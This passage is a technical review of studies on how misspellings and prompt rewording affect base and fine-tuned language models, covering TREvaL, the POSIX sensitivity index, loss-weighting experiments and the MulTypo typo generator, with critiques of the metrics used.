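The judge, which comes from Beaver's own project, is another possible source of bias. Its name, the Beaver-7B Reward Model, suggests that Beaver's developers used it to train Beaver, though the preprint does not confirm this. If they did, Beaver's lead on clean questions would partly reflect real helpfulness and partly a style that the judge scores highly. Neither would necessarily carry over to questions far more garbled than the ones in training. A reward model from another project might therefore give Beaver a lower clean score and a smaller drop, and rescoring the existing replies would be an easy way to check.

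The judge is also a fine-tuned version of Alpaca-7B, so it may misread some misspelled words the same way Alpaca does and accept an answer about the wrong word that a reader would reject. Beaver is derived from Alpaca too, so it is unclear which of the two would benefit more from this.

In both families, RLHF trained the models for safety as well as helpfulness. A cautious model may respond to an unreadable question by asking what the user meant, as Llama-2-7B-chat did with the question about the rainbow bridge. Such a reply can score as unhelpful, and this would happen mostly at the heaviest level of misspelling, where the tuned models look worst.

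The preprint gives no error bars. If rewards vary from question to question with a standard deviation of about 20 points (a guess from the printed examples), the average over 1,000 questions has a standard error of 20/√1000, or about 0.6 points. The difference between two averages then has a standard error of about 0.9 points, or somewhat less if the same questions are hard both times. Comparing two models' drops adds more noise. The 5.3-point gap between Beaver and Alpaca at the heaviest misspelling is still well outside that range, but the 0.9-point gap between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, averaged over all conditions, could be noise.

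Error bars would reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The RLHF comparison uses one Alpaca and one Beaver, so it describes a single training run, and another run with different preference data might have given a different result. Sensitivity to typos has persisted since these 2023 models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that swapped letters still lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 13 points at 70 billion parameters. TREvaL's figures can't show whether RLHF contributes to this sensitivity in current models.

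### Harmlessness

The cost model gives another set of results by stage. A rise in cost means that it scored the replies as more harmful:

| Model | Clean cost | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 33.3 | −0.9% |
| Alpaca-7B | 27.2 | +7.5% |
| Beaver-7B | 25.3 | +7.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35.1 | +6.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 29.1 | +0.3% |

The robustness of harmlessness fell with SFT in the first family, then stayed level through RLHF. It rose with tuning in the second family, Llama-2. Wang and colleagues credit both SFT and RLHF for this improvement, but they had no version with only SFT, so they cannot tell whether both helped.

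Much of the contradiction comes from the two base models. The heaviest misspelling lowered Llama-7B's cost score by 13% and raised Llama-2-7B's by 15%. There is no obvious reason why misspelling a search query should make one model safer and the other more dangerous. Given how the cost model scored plainly harmless replies, these differences probably have more to do with the kind of irrelevant text each model writes than with safety.

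### The loss-landscape figure

Wang and colleagues offered a further argument from the models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They plotted the loss landscapes of Llama-7B, Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B. A plot of this kind usually starts from the trained weights *θ*, picks two random directions *d₁* and *d₂* in the space of all possible weights, and shows the loss at points around the start:

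$$L(\theta + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2)$$

The landscape is flat if the loss hardly changes as *a* and *b* move away from zero, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. In a flat landscape, small changes to the weights do little harm. Wang and colleagues conclude from the figure that each stage of fine-tuning made the model more vulnerable.

The wording in the TREvaL paper implies the opposite. It describes Llama as having considerably lower flatness than Alpaca, and Alpaca as having notably lower flatness than Beaver, which would make Beaver the flattest of the three and, by the paper's own logic, the most robust. "Flatness" is most likely a slip for "sharpness", but the figure would be weak evidence even if the wording were right.

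The landscape shows what happens when the weights change and the input stays the same, whereas a misspelling changes only the input. For any one prompt, some change to the weights would have the same effect on the model as a given typo. But a random direction among billions is very unlikely to resemble that change, and another prompt would need a different one.

Flatness can also differ between models that behave identically. Take a tiny model that multiplies its input *x* by two weights in turn. With weights 1 and 1 it returns *x*, and with weights 10 and 0.1 it also returns *x*. No change to the input could ever tell them apart. Now add 0.1 to every weight:

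| Weights | Output before | Weights after adding 0.1 | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | *x* | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21*x* |
| 10 and 0.1 | *x* | 10.1 and 0.2 | 2.02*x* |

The second model looks much sharper than the first but is exactly as robust to typos. Some pairs of layers in large language models can be rescaled against each other in the same way. Researchers can correct for this by scaling each change to the size of the weights it affects. This makes landscapes easier to compare, but they still measure the effect of changing the weights rather than the input. The figure also isn't independent evidence, since it uses the same three models as the drop rates. At most, it offers a possible explanation for a pattern that the drop rates would first have to establish.

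### Other studies of a single training step

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a more favourable result for RLHF. It found that models generalized better to new inputs after RLHF than after SFT, especially when the inputs differed a lot from the training data, though their outputs were less varied. The new inputs were different kinds of text, such as news articles for a model trained to summarize Reddit posts, rather than damaged versions of familiar inputs. A model that handles new kinds of text well can still do badly on damaged inputs.

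Few, if any, later studies have compared how the same model handles misspelled questions before and after RLHF, as TREvaL did. The most similar recent studies change the prompt's wording or layout rather than its spelling.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions while making small changes to the prompt template, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers". They looked beneath the chosen answer at how much each combination of words contributes to it. Let *v* be the log-odds that the model gives the right answer when it sees only certain words of the question, with the rest masked. For two words, the contribution of having them together is

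$$I_{\{1,2\}} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For "green" and "hand", this isolates the meaning "beginner", which neither word has alone. By this measure, a model is sensitive if these contributions change a lot between templates. Most of the important contributions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same.

Qin and colleagues found that instruct and chat models were less sensitive than base models, the reverse of TREvaL's conclusion. They credit supervised fine-tuning, but instruct and chat models usually get preference training as well, so this comparison can't separate the two effects, and neither can the one between Llama-2-7B and its chat version. Qin and colleagues also tested changes to the text around a question, while TREvaL altered the question itself.

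In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) isolated the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). He fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using the same instruction throughout. Before and after, he measured how much the models' ranking scores varied across paraphrases of that instruction. The standard deviation fell by 54% to 71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It showed no clear change in the 8-billion model, partly because that model was much steadier to begin with. On a second task, product search, SFT seemed to make the 8-billion model more sensitive when it wrote its answer freely, but not when Choi compared the likelihoods of the two permitted labels, so the scoring method alone could reverse the apparent effect of SFT.

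The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) describes small models (78 million to 1.3 billion parameters) trained with reinforcement learning to act in text-based environments. The training made them more sensitive to how the prompt was phrased, which the paper calls prompt overfitting. Adding a training term that discouraged dependence on the phrasing reduced this sensitivity.

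Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found the opposite with a newer model and a different reward. Their questions list who stands in front of whom in a line of 4 to 1,024 people, then ask about the two at the ends. A reworded version turns some statements round, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles the list. They trained Qwen3.5-9B either with SFT or with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and scores each one against the others. The training data left out the front/behind wording used in this test:

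| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Drop rate | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 53.3% | 4.1% | 57.3% |
| After SFT (steadiest version) | 56.2% | 54.5% | 3.0% | 58.3% |
| After GRPO | 81.2% | 75.1% | 7.5% | 73.3% |

SFT taught the model the relations in its training data perfectly but hardly helped with new ones. GRPO helped a great deal with new relations but nearly doubled the drop rate. Before GRPO, the model was close to guessing on these yes/no questions, so rewording them could not lower its accuracy much. After GRPO, it answered both the original and reworded versions correctly about 65% of the time, up from 33%. The drop rate alone would suggest that reinforcement learning had made the model more fragile, and TREvaL's comparison between a weak base model and its tuned descendants could mislead in the same way.

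Jiang and Zhai gave one point for a correct answer and up to half a point more when the model's answers agreed across four wordings of the same problem, so their result does not show what ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would do. They also report the better of two training runs, judged by consistency on relations left out of training. On lists of 256 or more people, even that run's two answers agreed less often than independent guesses with the same share of "yes" would.

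The two reinforcement learning results can be reconciled because the training differed. Jiang and Zhai's model saw several wordings of each problem and received extra reward for treating them alike, whereas prompt overfitting arises when a model can get its reward while depending on one phrasing. The usual form of RLHF falls between these cases. Its prompts are written by many people, but the model gets no reward for answering two versions of a question the same way. Its effect on robustness to typos may well depend on how many typos those prompts contain.

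Researchers could now test this better with OLMo 2 than with Beaver, because OLMo 2 has public checkpoints from before and after each training stage. *Broken Tokens?* used these checkpoints to study unusual tokenization and found that much of the robustness appeared at the SFT stage. Researchers could give the same checkpoints misspelled questions and score every reply against the clean question, which would separate the effects of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

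## POSIX: comparing base and tuned models by the probability of their answers

TREvaL's results depend on a reward model, whose scores are affected by style and have no fixed zero. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) instead used a Prompt Sensitivity Index, also called POSIX, which is based only on the probabilities a model gives to its own answers. When they misspelled open-ended instructions, every tuned model they tested had a higher index than its base model. This resembles TREvaL's claim that fine-tuning makes models more fragile, but a higher index doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

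### How the index works

Computing the index requires several wordings of one prompt. The model answers each wording, and the researchers then calculate the probability of each answer under each of the other wordings. This is easy because a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to any text.

Let the wordings be $x_1$ to $x_N$ and the answers $y_1$ to $y_N$, and let $L_j$ be the number of tokens in the answer $y_j$. The sensitivity for this prompt is

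$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\big|\log P(y_j|x_i) - \log P(y_j|x_j)\big|}{L_j}$$

The sum covers every ordered pair of different wordings, so ψ is the average shift per token. A model's POSIX is the average of ψ over the prompts in a dataset.

Suppose a model writes a 30-token answer to the clean veronica question and another to a misspelled version, with these invented log-probabilities:

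| Answer | Under its own wording | Under the other wording | Shift | Shift per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the clean question | −12.0 | −19.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| To the misspelled question | −15.0 | −19.5 | 4.5 | 0.15 |

The index is the average of 0.25 and 0.15, which is 0.20. With natural logarithms, this means a typical token is about 1.22 times as likely under one wording as under the other. Over 30 tokens the factor grows to about 400, so small values of the index can correspond to large changes in the probability of a whole answer.

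The formula doesn't use the correct answer. A model that gives the same answer to every wording, with the same confidence, scores zero whether that answer is right or wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues wanted this property because accuracy can't distinguish a model that repeats one mistake from one that makes a new mistake each time. The index also captures changes in confidence when the text of the answer stays the same, and it works for open-ended questions. Unlike a reward, it has a natural zero, where the wording makes no difference to the probabilities.

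A limitation of POSIX is that it measures how much answers change, not whether they get worse. A misspelling raises the index whether it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The researchers checked that the index rises with three properties, none of which measures quality: how varied a model's answers are, how much those answers differ in meaning, and how much the model's confidence in identical answers varies.

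### How they altered the prompts

Chatterjee and colleagues used about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 5,000 open instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The models generated 5 tokens for each MMLU question and 30 for each instruction. Every prompt had 20 misspelled versions, 20 in a different template (such as "Question:" for "Q:") and 20 paraphrases by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers calculated the index separately for each kind of change, always including the original prompt.

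The misspelled versions had errors in one, two, four or eight tokens, with five versions at each level. Each error added, dropped or swapped letters, or replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Eight errors are a lot for an Alpaca instruction such as "Describe the best way to store fresh berries", which has only eight words.

The index also compares every wording with every other. Of the 420 ordered pairs among 21 wordings, 43% include at least one version with eight errors, and fewer than 10% include the original. The published averages therefore mostly reflect comparisons between two misspelled prompts. The index could give a poor estimate of how far the answer to a misspelled prompt departs from the answer to the clean one, which is what matters to a user.

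### Misspellings before and after tuning

These are the results for misspellings in four pairs of models, with standard deviations across prompts:

| Model | Open instructions, base | Open instructions, tuned | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.146 ± 0.115 | 0.246 ± 0.175 | 0.083 ± 0.073 | 0.082 ± 0.103 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.123 ± 0.091 | 0.184 ± 0.152 | 0.086 ± 0.097 | 0.087 ± 0.090 |
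| Mistral-7B | 0.180 ± 0.140 | 0.195 ± 0.130 | 0.065 ± 0.060 | 0.105 ± 0.098 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.355 ± 0.305 | 0.646 ± 0.378 | 0.197 ± 0.207 | 0.527 ± 0.485 |

On open instructions, the index rises in all four pairs, by 8% for Mistral and about 80% for OLMo. On MMLU, it is flat for both Llama models and rises for the other two. The researchers tested Llama-2-13B separately and found that, as with the 7B version, its index rises on open instructions, from 0.141 to 0.222.

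The standard deviations are large, often nearly as large as the averages, because prompts differ a lot from one another. This doesn't make the averages unreliable. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error of each Mistral average is about 0.002, so even Mistral's rise of 0.015 is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. But that rise is about a ninth of the standard deviation, so for any one prompt it hardly matters which version of Mistral a person uses. The rise for Llama-2-7B is more noticeable, at about two thirds of a standard deviation.

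The flat result for Llama-2 on MMLU changes when the prompt includes one worked example. With the example, misspellings gave an index of 0.026 for the base model and 0.048 for the chat version. The example made both models less sensitive, but it helped the base model more.

Other kinds of change to the open instructions gave very different results:

| Model | Templates, base | Templates, tuned | Paraphrases, base | Paraphrases, tuned |
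|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.202 | 0.164 | 0.252 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.249 | 0.413 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.217 | 0.124 | 0.242 | 0.296 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.369 | 0.192 | 0.281 | 0.633 |

After tuning, the sensitivity of output probabilities to templates fell or stayed level, while their sensitivity to paraphrases rose in every pair of models. A plausible reason for the fall is that a base model takes the layout as a clue to the kind of document it is continuing, whereas a tuned model will answer the instruction under almost any heading.

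The templates could also have put the tuned models at a disadvantage. Those listed in the paper use plain headings such as "Q:" and "A:", without the special markers that surround user messages in chat models' training data. A tuned model may be less consistent in an unfamiliar format, and might have had a lower index in its usual one.

### Instruction tuning without RLHF

Like TREvaL's Llama-2 pair, these pairs can't show which stage of tuning made the difference. To isolate instruction tuning, Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on FLAN, a large collection of language tasks written as instructions. These are the results on open instructions:

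| Change | Model | Base | FLAN only | Chat or instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | Llama-2-7B | 0.146 | 0.317 | 0.246 |
| Misspellings | Mistral-7B | 0.180 | 0.284 | 0.195 |
| Paraphrases | Llama-2-7B | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.660 |
| Paraphrases | Mistral-7B | 0.242 | 0.278 | 0.296 |

For misspellings, instruction tuning alone raised the index, and the FLAN models were more sensitive than the developers' own versions. Meta did not build Llama-2-chat from the FLAN model, so the columns are not successive stages of training, and comparing them can't show whether preference training reverses some of the increase. The difference could just as well come from the data, since FLAN contains many classification and multiple-choice tasks and little that resembles conversation.

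Chatterjee and colleagues write that the chat versions were less sensitive than the FLAN models in most cases, except for template changes on MMLU. Paraphrased open instructions are another exception, especially for Llama-2, where the FLAN model was almost as steady as the base model but the chat version's sensitivity index was two and a half times as high.

### Changing what the loss counts

The same four researchers later looked for a cause in the loss function. Instruction tuning normally counts only the response. The model reads the prompt, but its errors in predicting the prompt's tokens add nothing to the loss. For prompts $p_i$ and responses $r_i$, the standard loss is

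$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |r_i|}\sum_i\sum_j \log P\big(r_i^{(j)}\,\big|\,p_i, r_i^{(<j)}\big)$$

where $r_i^{(j)}$ is the *j*-th token of the response and $r_i^{(<j)}$ stands for the tokens before it. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave the two kinds of token separate weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[\lambda_p\sum_j \log P\big(p_i^{(j)}\,\big|\,p_i^{(<j)}\big) + \lambda_r\sum_j \log P\big(r_i^{(j)}\,\big|\,p_i, r_i^{(<j)}\big)\Big]$$

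Here *n* is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. Setting $\lambda_p$ to 0 and $\lambda_r$ to 1 gives the standard loss. Setting both to 1 treats the prompt like any other text, as pretraining does.

They tried every pair of values from 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 except zero for both, which makes 35 settings. With five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three instruction datasets of 1,000 to 150,000 examples, this produced 525 fine-tuned models. They calculated POSIX for each model on variants of 5,000 Alpaca prompts. They report a single index per model, so the results don't isolate the effect of misspellings.

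The standard loss gave the lowest index in 1 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. This is no worse than chance, because if all 35 settings were equally good, each would come first in fewer than one of the 15 on average. The comparison with the base models is more informative. Standard tuning often made a model more sensitive than its base model, and for Llama-3-8B it did so with all three datasets. This evidence is cleaner than that from the 2024 pairs, because the base and tuned models differ only in their supervised training.

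The tuned models had seen some of the test prompts in training. The test prompts come from Alpaca, and one of the three training sets is a cleaned version of Alpaca, while another includes GPT-4's responses to Alpaca's instructions. A model could be unusually confident about a prompt from its training data and less confident about a misspelled copy, which would raise the index. This can't be the whole explanation, because the index for Llama-3-8B also rose after tuning on LIMA, a small hand-picked set from other sources.

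Lower weights on the response consistently reduced sensitivity. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a moderate response weight, since very low ones hurt benchmark performance. They suspect that full weight encourages a model to memorize patterns in the responses. Another possibility is that a low response weight can leave the model closer to its base version. When the prompt weight is zero, reducing the response weight shrinks the whole loss, which with some optimizers makes each update smaller.

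They offer an explanation for the harm done by the standard loss. They measured the average log-probability per token of prompts and responses from one of the training sets, before and after tuning. The standard loss lowered the probability of the prompts in all three models shown, and left the probability of the responses largely unchanged in two of them. They suggest that a model that has become worse at predicting prompts may also be worse at understanding them. Weighted tuning with a positive prompt weight raised the prompts' probability again.

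This hypothesis is reasonable, but the only evidence for it is that two things happened together. A model could become much worse at predicting which question somebody will ask without becoming any worse at answering it. The measurements also used intact prompts. If tuning weakens a model's grasp of misspelled ones, a more direct sign would be a shrinking gap between the probability of the intended word and those of other readings of the typo.

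The researchers then trained all 525 models with DPO. They report benchmark scores for the resulting models but no POSIX values, so the experiment doesn't show whether preference training increases or reduces the sensitivity.

### When concentrated probabilities raise the index

Both studies depend on the same index, which may not compare base and tuned models fairly. Tuning concentrates a model's output on fewer continuations. If a base model spreads its probability over many ways to begin an answer and a tuned model puts nearly all of it on one, a typo that changes the most likely opening will shift the tuned model's probabilities much further, even if the new opening is as good as the old one.

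Recent work leaves little doubt about the concentration. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured it with a branching factor:

$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}|x)\Big)$$

*H* is the entropy of the model's output over *N* tokens, given the prompt *x*. If the model always chose among four equally likely tokens, the branching factor *B* would be 4. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than base models. The difference could be much larger at the start of an answer, where *B* fell from about 12 in base models to 1.2 in tuned ones. POSIX covers only the first 30 tokens of an open answer, so it compares the models near the point where their branching factors differ most.

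This concentration can begin before RLHF. Yang and colleagues followed one public training pipeline on a story-writing task and found that supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, each lowered it only slightly more, to 2.17. In OLMo 2, supervised tuning had the larger effect at 7 billion parameters and DPO at 13 billion. So the objection would also predict the rise in POSIX after instruction tuning alone.

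Concentration can push the index either way, however. Imagine a position in an answer where only two words are possible. A second model has the same preferences as the first but holds them more strongly, so that its odds are the first model's odds raised to the fifth power. The table follows the word that is likelier under the first wording of the prompt:

| Effect of the new wording | Model | Probability, first wording | Probability, second wording | Shift in log-probability |
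|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word stays likelier | Original | 80% | 70% | 0.13 |
| Same word stays likelier | Concentrated | 99.9% | 98.6% | 0.01 |
| Other word becomes likelier | Original | 60% | 40% | 0.41 |
| Other word becomes likelier | Concentrated | 88% | 12% | 2.03 |

The original and concentrated models give a user identical text if both always write the likelier word. But concentration cuts the shift by 90% when rewording the prompt doesn't change which word is likelier, and multiplies it by five when it does. In a 30-token answer, one changed word would add 0.07 to the concentrated model's shift per token and 0.01 to the original model's. The gap between Llama-2-7B and its chat version is mostly no bigger than that difference.

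This fits the results fairly well. An open instruction has many acceptable answers, so a small change in the prompt can easily change a model's answer from "a female name" to "a girl's name". A multiple-choice question has only one correct letter, and a model that answers correctly will usually give the same letter after the change. Tuning should therefore raise the index more on open instructions than on MMLU, as it did for both Llama models. But a real loss of understanding would also change the wording of answers, and the index alone can't distinguish it from harmless rewording.

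Tasks that call for unpredictability are an extreme case. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reviews evidence that base models are better than tuned ones at picking random numbers, because the tuned models give only a few biased outputs. If a tuned model nearly always picks 7 for one wording and 42 for another, its POSIX index will be very high, even though neither number is a worse answer.

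Concentration can even make a model's answers more dependable. When Yang and colleagues sampled tokens more randomly, Llama-3-70B's score on science questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while its tuned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured sensitivity to wording as the average difference in correctness, or in judged quality, between two wordings of the same request. It similarly found that the more confident a model was of the right answer, the less its correctness depended on the wording. This corresponds to the upper half of the table, where the more likely word stays the same.

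Other measures built on output distributions have a related problem. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) samples answers to several paraphrases of a question and divides the variance due to paraphrasing by the total variance. The total includes the variance between repeated answers to the same wording, which tuning tends to shrink. If paraphrasing contributes 1 unit of variance and repetition contributes 4, the ratio is 20%. If repetition's contribution then falls to 1 unit while paraphrasing's stays the same, the ratio rises to 50%.

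Some shift in probability seems hard to avoid in any model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derived an approximate ceiling on it:

$$|\Delta \log P(y|h)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla_h \log P(y|h)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

Here *h* is the model's internal representation of the prompt, Δ*h* is the difference in *h* between two wordings, and the gradient measures how strongly the answer's log-probability responds to changes in *h*. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two wordings grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, so the upper bound never came close to zero. A high upper bound doesn't prove that the actual shift is large. A further experiment gives better evidence. When Liu and Chu forced the two representations to match at one layer, the model became less sensitive.

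A simple test of the objection would be to raise the tuned model's temperature, which flattens its probabilities, until its branching factor matches the base model's, and then recalculate POSIX. In the two-word example, this would remove the difference completely. With real models the match would be rough, because tuning does more than sharpen every choice equally, but a remaining gap would be much better evidence that typos affect tuned models more.

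The measure that Qin and colleagues used already removes some of the effect of scale. For each important combination of words, they rescaled its contribution to the answer, took the difference between two prompts, and divided by the average size of the two contributions. Multiplying all of a model's contributions by five would leave the result unchanged. On this measure, where lower is steadier, tuning helped in all four families that POSIX covers:

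| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.716 | 1.691 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.655 | 1.473 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 1.752 | 1.631 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.699 | 1.587 |

These scores come from small template changes on multiple-choice questions, where POSIX also fell with tuning in three of the four pairs. The results conflict on open tasks, where Qin and colleagues again found tuned models steadier, including with paraphrased prompts. Under paraphrasing, POSIX rose with tuning in every pair and more than doubled in two. The two teams used different prompts, but their different treatment of scale is a likely reason for the disagreement. Qin and colleagues did not test misspellings, so it is unknown whether the rise in POSIX for typos would also disappear under their measure.

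## MulTypo: typing errors in twelve languages, base models against tuned ones

POSIX counts any change in a model's answers, whether or not they get worse. A more direct test is to give base and tuned models the same misspelled questions and compare their scores. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran this test on nine pairs of models in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, using MulTypo, a program that imitates slips on a physical keyboard in 12 languages. They conclude that instruction tuning raises scores on clean text but may make models more brittle. The claim about brittleness depends on whether one measures the absolute drop in score or the drop rate.

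### How MulTypo makes a typo

A typo rate of 10% means one error for every ten words. For each error, the program makes three random choices:

1. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because longer words attract more typos. In "what is the meaning of veronica in english?", the first error falls on "veronica" about 18% of the time and on "is" about 9%. After each hit, the program halves that word's weight, which spreads the errors out.
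2. It picks a position in the word. It never picks the first letter, where real typists seldom slip. The last letter has twice the weight of the second, and the weights rise evenly in between.
3. It picks a kind of error. Replacing a letter, deleting one and swapping two each have a probability of 28.25%, and inserting one has 15.25%.

The keyboard layout then limits which errors the program can make. It can replace a letter only with one directly to the left or right on the keyboard, so "Veronica" can become "vetonica" but not "vejonica". It swaps two letters only if different hands type them, since such errors tend to come from one hand getting ahead of the other. This allows "veroncia" but not "vreonica".

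MulTypo does not alter numbers, whether written as digits or words, so its typos cannot change the right answer to a mathematics problem by changing a number. Liu, Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the typos slightly less realistic.

cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, the released package, turns "This is an example sentence" into "Thi is an ezample sentence" at a rate of 25%. It also allows slips to the row above or below, which the published experiments did not, so later users may get slightly different typos.

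### Whether the typos resemble real ones

Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with a naive program that makes the same four kinds of error but ignores the keyboard layout. They asked at least 15 people per language to read 30 sentences, half from each program, and say whether the typos looked natural. In English, readers judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, against 4.8 of the naive program's 15. The difference was smaller in Russian, at 9.7 against 7.7. MulTypo did significantly better in six of the seven languages. The exception was Arabic, where MulTypo scored 6.0 and the naive program 6.6.

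Two thirds of these sentences had typo rates of 40% or 70%, and in every language people found them less natural than the sentences with a 10% rate. A 70% rate puts about six errors into the eight-word veronica question, so the results at 10% are the best guide to ordinary use.

The tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters also scored higher with MulTypo's typos than with naive ones. The difference was statistically clear on mathematics and reading comprehension at every typo rate, and on translation at 70%, but not on inference or exam questions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because models' pretraining data already contains realistic typos.

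MulTypo may also do less damage because it leaves numbers and first letters unchanged. If the naive program alters them, that alone could explain much of the difference on mathematics.

The human ratings can't show whether MulTypo's typos harm models as much as real ones, because they measure only how natural a typo looks. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2024), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected real misspellings in six languages from Wikipedia's edit history. These misspellings lowered the scores of older models such as mT5 and BLOOM by 2.3 to 4.3 points on average. The models are too different for a direct comparison with MulTypo's results, and Wikipedia misspellings are an odd sample of typing errors because they exclude those the writer corrected before saving.

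### Nine pairs of models

The 18 models come from three families. Each family has a small, a medium and a large size, and each size has a base and a tuned version:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | Highly multilingual |
| Qwen3 | 1.7, 4, 8 | Highly multilingual |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 | Mostly English |

The five tasks were inference (XNLI), reading comprehension (Belebele), exam questions (MMMLU), school mathematics (MGSM) and translation to and from English (Flores200). The test items had typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, but the instruction had none. For the main results, the prompt included three worked examples, which also had typos except in their answers.

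Liu, Zhao and colleagues call the tuned versions "instruction-tuned", but that label covers all of each developer's tuning. OLMo 2's tuning, for example, also includes DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Like most of the earlier comparisons, this one can't show which stage caused a difference.

Tuning generally raised scores on both clean and misspelled items. But at typo rates of 10% and 40%, the tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. The main example is mathematics, where the tuned Gemma models averaged about 48 on clean problems and 33 at the 40% rate, a drop of 15 points, or 31% of the clean score.

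The paper shows the base models' scores only as bars in a chart, without printed values, so we can't calculate an exact drop rate to compare with that 31%. But if a tuned model started with a higher score than its base version and lost only "as many" points, its drop rate is lower. Its drop rate is higher only if the ratio of its loss to the base model's loss is greater than the ratio of their clean scores. For example, if a base model scored 30 on the clean mathematics problems and lost 10 points, its drop rate would be 33%, slightly worse than tuned Gemma's, even though Gemma lost 15 points. The base model would look more robust by both measures only if it lost fewer than 9.4 points.

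The claim that instruction tuning may increase brittleness therefore holds for some tasks and typo rates when the drop is measured in points, but the printed figures do not establish it for drop rates. Liu, Zhao and colleagues make the claim in their abstract, but in the results section they describe tuned models as "equally brittle", which fits the evidence better.

Another weakness of the mathematics scores is that the researchers cut off every answer after 200 tokens, and a model that has not reached its result by then gets no credit. This may be one reason why the tuned Qwen models averaged only about 40 on clean problems. If typos lead a model to restate the question or comment on the spelling, it will reach the limit more often, especially if it is the version that writes longer answers. Some of the 15-point loss could come from these cut-offs.

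### Two measures in one paper

For model size, Liu, Zhao and colleagues used the drop rate instead, and found that larger models were more robust. Their figures also allow the absolute drops to be worked out. These are the losses of the tuned models at a typo rate of 10%, averaged over tasks and languages:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
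| OLMo 2 | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

The medium model lost the most points in every family, and the large Gemma and OLMo models lost about as many as the small ones. The apparent benefit of size in those two families comes from higher scores on text without typos. Qwen shows no benefit from size by either measure.

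The paper calls larger models more robust because they lose a smaller share of a higher score, but it doesn't apply the same reasoning to tuned models. Neither size nor tuning does much to reduce the number of points lost. Size does lower the drop rate, the share of the score lost, in two of the three families, and tuning might well lower it too.

### Mathematics against inference

Typos did the least harm on XNLI, the inference task. The tuned Qwen models scored almost the same at a 10% typo rate as on clean items, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points even at 70%. On Belebele, which asks multiple-choice questions about a passage, Qwen's scores fell from over 50 to around 45 at the lowest typo rate. On mathematics, they fell by about a third, from around 40 to around 27, at the highest rate.

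Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that typing errors disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. That is plausible, since a mathematics problem often depends on every clause, while a few intact words can be enough to spot a contradiction. But a weak model's score also has less room to fall on XNLI, because guessing among the three options gets 33% right, while guessing almost never solves a mathematics problem.

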